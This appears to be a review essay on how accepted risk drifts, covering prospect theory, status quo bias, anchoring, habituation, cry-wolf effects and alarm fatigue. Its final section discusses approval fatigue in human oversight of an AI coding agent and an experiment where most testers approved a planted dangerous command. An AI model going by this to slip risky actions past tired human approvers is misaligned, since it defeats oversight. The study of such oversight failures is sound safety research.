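Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect theory*, proposed that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, rather than by their final wealth, and that losses count for more than gains of the same size. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) later estimated the value of a gain of x as x^0.88 and the value of a loss of x as −2.25 times x^0.88.

The loss weight of 2.25 is convenient for examples, but it is not a universal constant. A meta-analysis by Brown, Imai and colleagues found an average just under 2. Walasek and Stewart (2015) made loss aversion disappear, and even reverse, by changing the range of gains and losses that participants saw during the experiment.

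### How far reference points move

Prospect theory did not specify how a reference point changes over time. Arkes, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2007), in *Reference Point Adaptation*, tried to measure this by asking finance students about an imaginary share bought for $30. One group read that the share had risen to $36 last month. On average, they said a price of $40.24 would make them just as happy this month. If equal happiness requires an equal gain over the reference point, their reference point had risen by $4.24, or 71 percent of the original gain. A second group read that the share had fallen to $24 and said, on average, that a price of $21.49 would make them just as sad. Their reference point had fallen by only $2.51, or 42 percent of the loss.

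The difference was smaller when 100 students traded for real money. Their reference points moved by 96 percent of a gain and 86 percent of a loss. These percentages are rough because Arkes and colleagues had to infer the reference points from selling prices, and they assumed a much more sharply curved value function than Tversky and Kahneman's. In an unpaid version using the same method, the reference point apparently moved by more than the gain. The finding that people adapt faster to gains than to losses is more reliable because it appeared with both methods.

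A rise in danger is a loss, so these results suggest that people adapt to it more slowly than to an improvement in safety. But slower adaptation may not prevent drift. If people in the earlier adaptation model closed 42 percent of the gap each year instead of half, the gap would settle at about 2.4 instead of 2, still below the alarm threshold of 3.

The students' reference points also adapted further if they had sold the share and bought it back at the same price. Arkes and colleagues explain this as closing one mental account and opening another. A new decision can apparently move the reference point even if nothing about the share has changed.

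A different experiment casts doubt on the adaptation model itself, which assumes that people form a new reference point just by adjusting the previous one. In *Reference Point Formation Over Time*, Baucells, Weber and Welfens (2007) showed students the price history of a share and asked at what selling price they would feel neither happy nor unhappy. The first and last prices influenced their answers most, while the highest price had only a marginal effect and the lowest almost none. The published version, *Reference-Point Formation and Updating*, adds that the prices in between had smaller weights, which were no lower for older prices. It concludes that reference prices are not recursive, meaning that people don't form them in the way the model assumes.

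The difference matters for drift. Suppose people's reference point is the average of the first level of risk they knew and the current level. The gap between the current risk and that reference point is half of the total rise, so it keeps growing as long as the risk does. In the earlier example, where the risk rose by one unit a year from zero, the gap would reach 3 in year 6 and the alarm would sound.

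But an investor has a good reason to remember the purchase price, whereas few people could say how dangerous a technology was when they first encountered it. People who encounter it later start from a higher level of danger. The students also saw the whole price history at once, so the experiment provides little evidence about what people remember after several years.

### Why people keep what they would have refused

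Loss aversion can make people reject a system and later refuse to give it up, even if its benefits and risks stay the same. Suppose a system has a benefit of 10 and an expected harm of 6 in the same units, and losses count 2.25 times as much as gains. For simplicity, this example leaves out the curvature of the value function.

Before deployment, the reference point is life without the system. The benefit is a gain of 10 and the risk is a loss of 6, so deployment scores 10 − 2.25 × 6 = −3.5, and people refuse it. If the system is deployed anyway, it becomes the new reference point. Withdrawal would then remove the risk, a gain of 6, and the benefit, a loss of 10. It scores 6 − 2.25 × 10 = −16.5, so people keep the system.

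In this example, refusing was a mistake because the benefit is larger than the risk. But loss aversion also keeps harmful systems in place, as the second column shows.

| | Benefit 10, risk cost 6 | Benefit 6, risk cost 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit minus risk cost, unweighted | +4 | −4 |
| Score for deploying the system | −3.5 | −16.5 |
| Score for withdrawing it once deployed | −16.5 | −3.5 |

People would deploy a system with a benefit of 10 only if its risk cost was below 4.4, but once they had it, they would withdraw it only if the risk cost exceeded 22.5. A risk that grew without anyone having to approve it, for example because criminals found new uses for the system, could therefore reach about five times the level people would originally have accepted.

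A partial shift in the reference point is enough for this to happen. If it has moved a fraction f of the way from life without the system to life with it, keeping the system scores −3.5 × (1 − f) and withdrawing it scores −16.5 × f. Keeping it is better once f exceeds 0.175. In the stock questionnaire, reference points moved much further than that over an imagined month.

Loss aversion alone does not cause accepted risk to drift upward. It discourages every new step, since people judge an upgrade that adds risk in the same way as a new system. It also discourages restarting a system that an accident has shut down. Loss aversion makes a step hard to reverse once taken, but accepted risk keeps rising only if something else drives each new step, such as a competitor's launch, an emergency, or an executive who will earn the profit and bear little of the risk.

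Expectations might also supply the push. If investors already count on a launch, cancelling it feels like losing the benefit, and the score is −16.5 before anyone has used the system. Whether expectations work this way is unsettled. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu (2017) describe the evidence on how reference points form as scarce and mixed. In an experiment on risky choices, Koedijk, Noussair and colleagues, in *Reference Point Formation*, found that the status quo was the most common reference point, followed by an expectation stated by the experimenter and then the expected earnings of peers.

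### Evidence for status quo bias

Status quo bias is a preference for the current state of affairs, and loss aversion is only one possible cause of it. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave people hypothetical choices, such as how to invest an inheritance. People chose an investment more often when most of the money was already in it than when all the options were new. The same thing happened with real choices. When Harvard University added new health insurance plans, long-serving employees were less likely than recent hires to choose them.

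Xiao and colleagues (2021) repeated four of the hypothetical choices with online participants. They found status quo bias in three, including a decision about how to divide a budget between safer cars and safer highways, but not in the fourth, a choice of car colour.

A study of power cuts is more relevant to accepted risk. Hartman, Doane and Woo (1991) asked Californian electricity customers to choose between six combinations of price and reliability. Some customers had much more reliable service than others. Among those with reliable service, 60 percent preferred their current combination, and only about 6 percent wanted the less reliable service at a 30 percent lower price. Among those with unreliable service, 58 percent preferred their current combination, and only about 6 percent wanted the better service at a 30 percent higher price.

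Each group was thus content with a level of reliability that the other group rejected. Status quo bias is an obvious explanation, but customers with frequent power cuts may also have bought generators or learned to manage without electricity, which would make better service worth less to them. The hypothetical choices don't have this problem, because the experimenters decided which option was the status quo. But participants may still have assumed there was a good reason for the existing arrangement.

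### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, proposed a way to check for status quo bias. The test is to ask people who think increasing some quantity would be bad whether decreasing it would be bad too. If they say yes, they believe the present level is about the best possible, and they should be able to explain why. If they can't, they may be favouring it only because it is the present level.

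Suppose an aviation regulator accepts one fatal crash per 5 million flights. It rejects both cheaper maintenance that would double the rate and extra maintenance that would halve it. Both decisions may be right if the regulator has compared the cost of maintenance with the number of deaths. If it hasn't, its satisfaction with the current rate is suspicious, particularly if it was just as satisfied with a different rate ten years ago.

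The most common objection is that change itself has costs. Closing a plant means paying to dismantle it and putting people out of work, so expanding or closing it could be worse than leaving it alone. Bostrom and Ord accept that transition costs can justify the status quo, and they offer a second test that accounts for them.

In their example, a chemical in the water supply is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and a medical treatment could raise it by the same amount. Most people would presumably want the treatment. If the chemical later disappears, people will become more intelligent than they were at the start unless someone reverses the treatment. Anyone who would not reverse it apparently doesn't think the original level was best, so they need some other reason to oppose the same treatment in a world where the chemical never appeared.

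People also know more about what already exists. Operators of an old plant know which valves stick, and they have a record of its accidents, whereas a new design may fail in ways that nobody has thought of. This is a legitimate reason to prefer the old plant, to the extent that the record is informative. But experience at one level of risk doesn't justify accepting a higher one. For example, running a plant at half power for ten years doesn't provide much evidence that it is safe at full power.

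The philosopher Jacob Nebel (2015) defends the status quo on different grounds, arguing that people can reasonably want to preserve something valuable because it exists, even if they could replace it with something slightly better. His argument is plausible for a cathedral or a friendship, and it might apply to a way of life that depends on a dangerous technology, but it gives little reason to preserve a level of danger.

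### Anchoring

In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known demonstration of anchoring (1974), participants watched a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65, although the wheel obviously had nothing to do with the question.

Anchoring has replicated better than many findings in psychology. In the first Many Labs project, Klein and colleagues (2014) ran four anchoring questions in 36 samples with more than 6,000 participants, and the effects were larger than in the original study. But these anchors were informative, so it was partly sensible for participants to be influenced by them. For example, some participants read that the distance from San Francisco to New York was more than 1,500 miles, and others read that it was less than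 6,000 miles.

The evidence for anchoring is less consistent when the number is irrelevant or when people are stating what they would pay or accept. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) found very weak anchoring in people's valuations of ordinary goods and none in those of simple lotteries. Brewer and Chapman (2002) found that the effect of seeing a number was fragile if people had not compared it with the quantity they were estimating.

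Anchoring also affects estimates of catastrophic risk. Plous (1989) asked people how likely a nuclear war was. Those who first considered whether the chance was above or below 1 percent gave lower estimates than people without an anchor, while those who first considered 90 or 99 percent gave higher ones. This suggests that anchors matter most for risks with no accident record, since people have little else to base an estimate on.

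Whether anchoring encourages or prevents drift depends on which number people start from. If a safety team starts from last year's estimate and adjusts it too little, it will underestimate a growing risk. If it starts each time from an old, pessimistic estimate, it will be slow to recognize that a technology has become safer. In both cases the anchor changes perceived risk, but the lottery experiment gives some reason to doubt that it would also change how much risk people accept.

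### Judging against recent cases

Contrast shifts judgments in the opposite direction to anchoring. People who have just considered whether the chance of an accident at a plant is 90 percent may give a higher estimate for that plant, but they may call the same plant safe if they have just reviewed several others with very high accident rates.

In Helson's theory, the reference point is an adaptation level, a weighted average of what people are looking at, its background and what they remember. *Context Effects in the Judgment of Visual Relative-Frequency* reports that participants judged a given frequency to be higher when the frequencies they saw were generally low, which fits the theory. Frequencies resemble probabilities, so this experiment is closer to judging risk than most experiments on perception.

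Parducci's range–frequency theory replaces this average with the two comparisons in the earlier salesman example, position between the extremes and rank. The judgment J is a weighted average of the two:

J = w × (S − min)/(max − min) + (1 − w) × (rank − 1)/(N − 1)

S is the case, N is the number of cases, and w is the weight on the range. Suppose an inspector sets w at 0.5 and calls a plant dangerous if J is above 0.5. The inspector is judging a plant with a hazard score of 4.

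| Hazard scores of the plants seen | Position in the range | Position by rank | J for the plant that scores 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 10 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| 1, 4, 8, 9, 10 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 20 | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.45 |

The plant counts as dangerous in the first row. In the second row, bad plants have become common, so the same plant drops in rank and no longer counts as dangerous. In the third row, a single extreme plant has the same effect because it stretches the range. If this is how people judge technologies, one very bad product could make all the moderately bad ones look acceptable.

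Range–frequency theory can also explain why participants in the experiments by Levari and colleagues began to call purplish dots blue when blue dots became rare. With fewer blue dots, the purplish ones ranked higher in blueness. Levari tested this explanation in 2022 and, according to Albrecht and Spektor in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, found that the effect shrank or disappeared if the rarer category also included more extreme examples. These put the purplish dots further from the blue end of the range, which offset their rise in rank. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* reports two further experiments that replicated the colour shift. The theory predicted the shift's size and timing, but so did a rival model.

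Levari and colleagues tested 22 students on the opposite case, in which blue dots became more common. The share of blue dots was 6 percent in the first 200 trials, then rose in steps to 50 percent, where it stayed from trial 351 onwards. By the end, the students were less likely to call dots in the middle of the spectrum blue than at the start. Their idea of blue had narrowed, as the inspector's idea of a dangerous plant does in the second row.

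The effect does not appear everywhere. Albrecht and Spektor note that it seems to occur in judgments of women's body size but not men's, and that nobody knows whether the change lasts beyond the experiment. Ammalainen and Eppinger say in *Confidence in Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* that some people, particularly older adults, don't show it. Clearer Thinking failed to replicate the finding on women's bodies with 201 participants, but attributed this largely to the original design, which showed too few bodies of the ambiguous sizes people were most likely to reclassify.

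People who search for rare targets often show the reverse effect. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point out that in most research on visual search, observers become less willing to call an ambiguous item a target when targets are rare. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* explains that the direction of the effect can depend on whether people are told after each trial if they were right. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis of visual search, found that feedback made the usual shift away from reporting rare targets larger.

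This suggests that as threats become more common, people who get prompt feedback will become readier to call something a threat, while people without it will start to overlook the milder ones. A baggage screener may learn within seconds about a missed test weapon, but a committee that approves a small risk of catastrophe may wait decades to find out whether it was right. The committee is therefore more like the students judging dots, though the comparison is loose because the students faced no consequences for calling a dot purple.

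## Emotional habituation and rising risk-taking

Fear tends to fade when people meet the same danger many times without coming to harm. A climber who has become less afraid of a ledge may accept more risk and go further along it, even if she would still give the same odds of falling. Another climber may go further because she has learned that the ledge is solid and so perceives less risk. In most experiments on this subject, it is hard to tell these two cases apart.

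### What counts as habituation

Psychologists don't call every fading response habituation. *Learning in Plants*, a paper on the touch-sensitive plant *Mimosa pudica*, lists the usual marks, and four of them matter most here:

- **Decline.** The response weakens with repetition, quickly at first and then more slowly. If each exposure removes a fifth of what is left, a response of 10 falls to 8, then 6.4, and is down to about 1 after ten exposures. Weak or frequent stimuli produce the fastest decline.
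- **Recovery.** The response comes back, at least partly, if the stimulus stays away for long enough.
- **Specificity.** A different stimulus still gets a stronger response.
- **Dishabituation.** After a strong new stimulus, the response to the old one returns.

Recovery may be incomplete. *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation* quotes the standard description of long-term habituation, in which some effects last for hours, days or weeks.

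Habituation is specific to a stimulus, which helps to rule out tiredness as the cause of a declining response. In an experiment from *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness*, rats could switch on a light at the front of their chamber, and they did so less and less during the session. When the researchers moved the light to the back, the rats became more active than they had been at the start, so they can't have been worn out.

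*Habituation as optimal filtering* proposes a model in which a habituated response recovers more the more a new stimulus differs from the familiar one. If fear of a technology works the same way, people who have grown calm about one version will stay mostly calm about a slightly more dangerous one, but a much more dangerous version will frighten them. This would explain why small increases in danger cause little alarm, but it extrapolates far from a result about simple stimuli.

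Habituation is harder to distinguish from learning that something is safe. Suppose a man walks past a neighbour's large dog every day and after a month no longer flinches. He may have habituated, or he may have concluded that the dog is friendly. A strange dog would make him flinch in either case, so testing him with one doesn't settle the question. A sudden loud bang is more informative, because it could revive a habituated flinch but gives him no reason to change his mind about the dog. A month away might also revive it, although fear that has faded through learning often returns after a break too. The most direct check is to ask him how likely the dog is to bite. If his answer is the same as it was a month ago, learning can't explain why he has stopped flinching.

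### Adaptation to good and bad fortune

Research on hedonic adaptation, the way people's happiness adjusts to lasting changes in their lives, is often cited as evidence that people get used to almost anything. In the best-known study, Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman (1978) interviewed 22 lottery winners, 29 paralyzed accident victims and a comparison group of 22 people. The winners rated their present happiness at an average of 4.00 on a scale from 0 to 5, which was not significantly different from the comparison group's 3.82. The accident victims averaged 2.96, clearly lower than the comparison group.

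Brickman and his colleagues interviewed each person only once, so they couldn't watch anyone adapt. Panel studies, which follow the same people for years, found that adaptation is often incomplete. In German data, people who lost their jobs did not fully regain their earlier life satisfaction, even after finding new work. Diener, Lucas and Scollon (2006) therefore revised the theory. They argued that people have different normal levels of happiness, that these levels can change, and that some people adapt much more than others.

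These studies are only indirect evidence about risk because they measure how people feel about something that has already happened to them. A man who has adapted to using a wheelchair would not necessarily accept a higher chance of another accident.

### Walking a virtual plank

In *Escalating risk-taking is linked to emotional habituation*, Haj-Ali, Glickman and Sharot (2025) studied fear and risk-taking together. They recruited 160 people with an average age of about 22 and excluded one person's data because of a fault in the virtual reality equipment. Each participant wore a headset and walked on a real plank, 5.5 metres long and 1 centimetre thick, that lined up with a virtual one.

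The experiment had 15 trials. At the start of each, participants stood in a virtual lift at ground level and rated their anxiety and excitement from 0 to 10. The lift then took them up several hundred feet and opened onto the plank. They had 20 seconds to do whatever they liked, including standing still, and earned nothing extra by walking. The researchers recorded the furthest point each person reached. If someone stepped off and fell, this counted as the full 5.5 metres.

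Participants walked further as the trials went on, while their anxiety and excitement both fell. Those whose anxiety or excitement fell faster also increased their distance faster, but the links were weak. Differences in how fast anxiety fell accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in how fast risk-taking grew, and differences in how fast excitement fell accounted for about 3 percent. Participants' initial anxiety and excitement did not predict how fast their risk-taking grew.

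Haj-Ali and colleagues suggest that anxiety holds people back from taking risks, so they take larger ones once it fades. They also suggest that as excitement fades, people take larger risks to get the thrill back.

Participants might instead have walked further because they were getting better at walking the plank. To check, the researchers gave 30 other people the same task with the virtual plank at ground level. Twenty-nine of them reached the end on their first attempt, compared with only 8 of the 159 people in the main experiment. People could evidently walk the plank from the beginning, so practice does not explain why participants gradually went further. Another 35 people confirmed that points further along the high plank felt riskier.

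The study has several limitations. The researchers did not preregister it, so readers can't check whether they chose their analyses in advance. The participants were young and mostly women, and people with a severe fear of heights had been advised not to take part. The researchers planned to measure sweating as a physical sign of emotion, but the equipment failed after 53 participants, leaving only the emotions people reported to the experimenter. The main test of escalation excluded a person's trials after they first took the maximum risk. For those people, the last trial counted was always the riskiest, which probably exaggerates the upward trend.

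The biggest problem is that participants may have learned, correctly, that nothing bad would happen. They knew they were in a laboratory, and just under half of them stepped off the plank at least once and found the fall harmless. Someone who did this on the third trial would have reached the maximum quickly and then had 12 more trials to lose their anxiety. A harmless fall could therefore produce some of the link between fading anxiety and growing risk-taking. Haj-Ali and colleagues got the same results when they left out the trials with falls, but the later trials would still reflect what people had learned.

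If this is what happened, perceived risk fell, and accepted risk may not have changed. To test this, the researchers could have asked participants throughout how dangerous the plank seemed, or brought them back after a few weeks to see whether their caution had returned.

The experiment also can't show that small steps were necessary. Most participants did not go to the end on the first trial, and many went further on later trials, so repetition made them more willing. But they might have become just as willing if they had only stood at the lift door 14 times and looked down.

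### Lies that grow

According to Haj-Ali and colleagues, only one earlier study had directly measured how emotional habituation relates to people's decisions. *The Brain Adapts to Dishonesty* (Garrett, Lazzaro and colleagues, 2016) was a study of lying from the same laboratory. Participants, 55 in all, advised a partner on how much money was in jars of pennies. The partner was secretly working with the researchers. In some rounds participants earned more if the partner guessed too high, and they believed the partner didn't know this. The researchers estimated the size of each lie by comparing the advice with what the same person said about the same jar when honesty paid best.

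Over 60 trials, participants' lies grew when lying benefited them, whether their partner gained or lost. The lies did not grow when lying would have cost the participant money. In a follow-up with 25 people, participants also lied when only their partner gained, but these lies did not grow significantly. Boredom or fatigue would presumably have affected all the rounds, so neither is likely to explain the growth.

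Garrett and colleagues scanned the brains of 25 participants during the task, focusing on the amygdala, a region that responds to emotional events. A self-serving lie of a given size produced a weaker amygdala signal later in the experiment than earlier. Larger drops in the signal per pound of lying from one trial to the next tended to precede larger increases in the size of the following lie.

This study is better evidence than the plank study in two respects. The drop in the signal came before the larger lie, whereas the plank study compared trends over the whole session. Participants also got no feedback, and their pay depended on one trial drawn at random, so they couldn't learn from the results that lying was safe or profitable.

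It is still unclear whether fading emotion caused the lies to grow. Engelmann and Fehr (2016), in *The slippery slope of dishonesty*, call the increase "small but gradual" and want direct measures of arousal, since a weaker amygdala signal need not mean weaker guilt. In Scientific American's *Liar, Liar*, the neuroscientist Tom Johnstone says the brain result needs replication in a larger sample. Lying also doesn't increase in every experiment. *Cognitive load promotes honesty* reports a slight trend towards less lying over time in an exploratory analysis. Participants in that experiment were paid for every correct trial, and the paper suggests that they may have got used to the money, which would have offset any loss of guilt.

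The wider literature gives another reason for caution. Bartoš, in *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research*, analysed 286 test results from 99 articles and concluded that few of the findings were likely to replicate and that many studies had probably gone unpublished. Although this conclusion concerns the field as a whole, Garrett's experiment was small and needs independent replication.

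### Gradual and abrupt misconduct

To show that gradual change matters, researchers have to compare people who reach a point in small steps with those who reach it in one jump. Gino and Bazerman (2009) made this comparison for people watching others' misconduct, and argued that they miss slow changes. Bazerman no longer stands by the paper after a direct replication failed.

Nobody can now settle the matter by checking the original data. According to the Many Co-Authors record, Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, and Bazerman has neither the raw data nor what he would need to reproduce the published results. Harvard found that Gino had committed research misconduct in four other papers and revoked her tenure in 2025. She disputes the findings, and in *Out of Scope* she argues that Harvard's investigation came too late under the university's own rules. Misconduct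 in other papers doesn't prove that the 2009 data are false. But with a failed replication and no data to check, the paper should not count as evidence for drift.

Experiments on people's own misconduct have had conflicting results. One study, described by the Association for Psychological Science, found more cheating when temptation grew in steps. It included an experiment with 73 students, about 24 in each of three groups. *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (2017) found the opposite in four experiments. Participants were more likely to commit a severely corrupt act if they had the opportunity right away than if they had already committed minor ones. One possible reason is that a person who pays a single large bribe overrides their conscience only once, while someone who works up to it has to do so several times.

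Guilt may also matter less in decisions about risk. Cheats know they are breaking a rule, but an engineer who approves a slightly riskier design may not feel guilty. Habituation would then have no guilt to reduce, although it could still make her less afraid.

### Habituation on construction sites

Road workers spend their days near machines that could kill them. *Reducing Risk Habituation to Struck-By Hazards in a Road Construction Environment* (Kim, Anderson and Ahn, 2021) reports that 609 died in US road construction zones between 2011 and 2015. In its experiment, 32 students, half of whom had worked on construction sites, swept debris off a virtual road while a sweeping machine moved back and forth behind them and trucks passed in the next lane. The students had instructions to watch for the machines, and an eye tracker recorded when they looked round.

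In sessions of up to 20 minutes, the students looked round later and later, when the sweeping machine was already closer. This resembles both habituation and learning. Many explained afterwards that the vehicles had seemed to be moving normally and posed no threat. They had good reason to think so, since the sweeping machine had always reversed before it reached them.

Evidence from real worksites is harder to interpret. Kim and colleagues cite a study in which drivers who regularly worked with lift trucks underestimated the danger. They also cite studies in which workers who had been in accidents perceived more risk than those who had not. Such comparisons can't show that repetition made anyone less careful, because people who think a job is safe may stay in it longer.

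### Do jolts and breaks restore caution?

Kim and colleagues also tested whether a fright would make the students more careful. If a student ignored the sweeping machine more than 11 times, it drove at them. A truck also reversed into their lane after about 15 minutes. In the first session, 24 of the 32 students had a virtual accident.

A week later, those 24 looked round on 70 percent of the machine's approaches, up from 38 percent. The eight who had avoided an accident went from 71 to 78 percent, which could easily be chance. The accident seems to have helped, but the researchers did not choose at random who would have one. Students had accidents largely because they weren't looking, so they had more room to improve and might have done somewhat better the second time even without one.

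The improvement was also partial. The students' attention declined again during the second session, though more slowly among the 24 who had had an accident, and 10 of them had another. *Virtual Accident Curb Risk Habituation in Workers by Restoring Sensory Responses* (Kim, Grégoire and colleagues, 2023) reported a later experiment in which a virtual accident also restored some of the brain's response to the hazard. The 2021 study followed people for only a week, so it doesn't show whether the extra caution would last for months.

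There is less evidence about breaks. Habituation research predicts that some caution should return after a pause, but the plank experiment had only one session, and all the students in the road experiment had the same week off. Researchers would have to vary both breaks and accidents to separate their effects.

In September 1967, Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. Accidents fell at first but returned to roughly their earlier level within about two years. Drivers probably took more care while the roads felt strange and less as they got used to them. However, the government also lowered speed limits for the changeover, so extra caution may explain only part of the initial fall.

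## What repeated warnings do to attention

A warning is supposed to make people careful again after a danger has become familiar. But warnings become familiar too, and people who receive the same one every day often stop responding to it. This can happen for at least three reasons. Suppose a fire alarm goes off in an office most weeks:

- **Habituation.** One worker barely registers the bell any more. If someone asked her, she would say a fire is as likely as it ever was.
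- **Learned distrust.** Her colleague hears the bell perfectly well, but after twenty false alarms he doesn't believe it. This is the cry-wolf effect.
- **Sensible neglect.** Another worker knows that the bell rings whenever someone burns toast, and he can see the kitchen from his desk. The bell tells him almost nothing, and going outside costs him ten minutes. He would have ignored it on his first day if he had known all this.

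Each process predicts a different response when the warning changes.

| | Warnings become more accurate | The warning looks or sounds different | Responding becomes cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Little change if people still get the warning as often | Attention returns | Little change |
| Learned distrust | People respond more, once they trust the source again | Little change if the source is the same | People respond somewhat more |
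| Sensible neglect | People respond more as soon as they know | No change | People respond more |

Repeated warnings change perceived risk only when people learn to distrust them. A worker who is habituated to a warning ignores it without judging the danger, and someone who ignores a smoke alarm because he can see that the kitchen isn't on fire has judged the danger correctly.

Responding to an alarm is worthwhile if p × L is greater than C, where p is the chance that the danger is real when the alarm sounds, L is the loss that responding would prevent, and C is the loss that responding would cause. This is the same as p being greater than C/L. A warning can therefore be useful even if most of its alarms are false. For example, if going outside causes a loss of 1 and prevents a loss of 100, people should leave even when 98 out of 100 alarms are false.

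### Crying wolf

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz did the best-known early work on false alarms, described in his book *Cry Wolf* (1984). He told participants to expect a painful electric shock, cancelled it, and later threatened them again. They showed weaker physical signs of fear the second time, and Breznitz concluded that the cancellation had made the warning less credible. But habituation could also have weakened their reaction, and people who feel less fear may still take precautions.

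LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) studied precautions directly in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* by having students play the manager of a road maintenance company and decide each night whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of frost was above 20 percent (LeClerc, 2014, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*).

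The experiment covered 60 nights, 18 of them freezing. A computer program advised most of the participants. The researchers varied how high the chance of frost had to be before the program recommended salt, which changed the number of false alarms. It follows from LeClerc's figures that this also changed the number of frosts the program missed.

| Chance of frost at which the program advised salting | Nights it advised salting | False alarms | Frosts missed | Average trust (1 to 6) |
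|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 2.33 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 2.63 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 2.74 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 2.76 |

Trust was lower when there were more false alarms, as the cry-wolf effect predicts, but the difference was under half a point. Participants followed the program's advice less at both extremes. At 40 percent they were right to do so, because their own decisions had an average expected cost of $1,020 a night, based on each night's chance of frost, compared with $1,138 for following the program. At 10 percent they would have done better to follow it, at an expected cost of $963 a night instead of $1,056.

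The best available advice, at 20 percent, still produced false alarms 64 percent of the time. Cutting this to 60 percent made no significant difference to trust, decisions or compliance. But telling participants the chance of frost along with the advice improved their decisions and made them follow the advice more. This fits the idea that people neglect warnings partly because the warnings contain too little information, since someone who knows the chance of frost can compare it with the cost of salting.

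The experiment tested only false alarm rates from 53 to 68 percent, so it can't show what happens when nearly all warnings are false. The 354 participants in the analysis were also students playing for a few dollars, and nobody's life was at stake.

### Tornado warnings

About three out of four tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false alarm rates. When an area's rate was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher and expected injuries were 14 to 32 percent higher, other things being equal.

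Later surveys of people's responses to warnings have given conflicting results. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed more than 4,000 residents of the southeastern states and compared their answers with each county's warning record. Neither the county's actual false alarm rate nor its number of tornado warnings predicted whether people said they had taken protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to say they had acted, possibly because those who follow warnings closely notice more of the false ones.

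Respondents also had little idea how accurate their warnings were. On average they estimated the false alarm rate at 39 percent, when it was about 87 percent in their counties, and their estimates did not correlate with the recorded rates. A high local rate seems unlikely to make people distrust warnings if they don't know it is high, but they might still react to false alarms without being able to estimate how common they are. In an earlier survey of 804 people, which Lim and colleagues describe, the actual rate did not predict people's estimates of it, but people in counties with a higher actual rate were less likely to take protective action.

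None of these studies is decisive. Areas with more false alarms may differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier, and Simmons and Sutter could control only for the differences they had data on. Lim and colleagues relied on people's memory of what they had done. About 30 percent of their respondents lived in counties where every recent warning had been false, and most of the others lived in counties with high false-alarm rates, so the study had little variation for detecting an effect. A cry-wolf effect on tornado casualties is plausible, but nobody has established how large it is.

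Reducing false alarms also has a drawback. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that forecasters had started to require stronger evidence before issuing a warning, so they were more likely to miss tornadoes and gave residents less time to take cover. Simmons and Sutter estimated that false alarms and warning times had about equal effects on casualties, so they did not expect trading one for the other to save lives.

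### Security warnings and hospital alarms

Computer security warnings provide the clearest evidence that people habituate to a warning's appearance. In a 2015 study, Anderson, Vance and colleagues scanned people's brains while repeatedly showing them the same warnings. Activity in areas that process visual information fell sharply by the second viewing and kept falling. It fell much less when the warnings looked different each time.

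Vance, Anderson and colleagues followed this up in 2018 with two longer experiments. One combined brain imaging with eye tracking over a five-day working week. Participants' attention fell with repeated viewing and partly recovered overnight, both usual signs of habituation. In the other, people installed apps on their phones over three weeks and saw warnings about the permissions the apps requested. They heeded the warnings less over time, but the decline was much smaller among those who saw warnings that changed in appearance.

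People learned nothing new about the danger from the changed appearance, so neither distrust nor sensible neglect easily explains why it helped. But three weeks is too short to know whether people eventually get used to the changes too.

Habituation can also spread from one message to another. Vance and colleagues reported in 2019 that people who had dismissed many routine notifications paid less attention to a similar security warning, even if they had never seen it before.

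Ignoring security warnings can also be sensible. Cormac Herley argued in 2009 that users are often right to ignore security advice, because the time they would spend following it is worth more than the harm it would prevent. He pointed out that nearly all warnings about website certificates were false alarms.

People don't ignore every warning, though. Akhawe and Felt (2013) examined more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked through fewer than a quarter of the warnings about malicious software and fraudulent sites. They clicked through 70 percent of certificate warnings in Chrome but only about a third in Firefox, so a warning's design probably matters as well as how often it is false.

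Hospitals have a similar problem, which staff call alarm fatigue. Drew and colleagues (2014) counted about 2.5 million alarms, including silent ones, from patient monitors in one hospital's intensive care units in a single month. Of the heart rhythm alarms they checked, 89 percent were false. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) found that nurses in a children's hospital responded more slowly when more alarms in the previous two hours had required no action. Any of the three processes could explain the slower responses, as could a busy shift.

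### Approving an AI agent's actions

Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming agent, originally asked for a person's permission by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that after enough requests, people stop paying close attention to what they are approving, and calls this "approval fatigue."

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on programming tasks and approved or refused the agent's commands. At some point in each session, the permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command came early in the session and about 5 percent when it came after 50 or more requests.

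The decline looks like habituation, but it explains few of the failures. If testers had caught 17 percent of the dangerous commands throughout, they would have refused about 179 instead of 143. The additional 36 are a small share of the 910 they approved. Most testers missed the command even when they had seen few requests that day. Some may already have been habituated by earlier work with similar tools, and others may never have read such requests carefully.

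There are several reasons to be cautious about the decline itself:

- Each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who clicked through requests quickly may have been more likely to reach 50.
- Later requests may have differed from earlier ones in other ways, such as the stage of the task or how tired the testers were.
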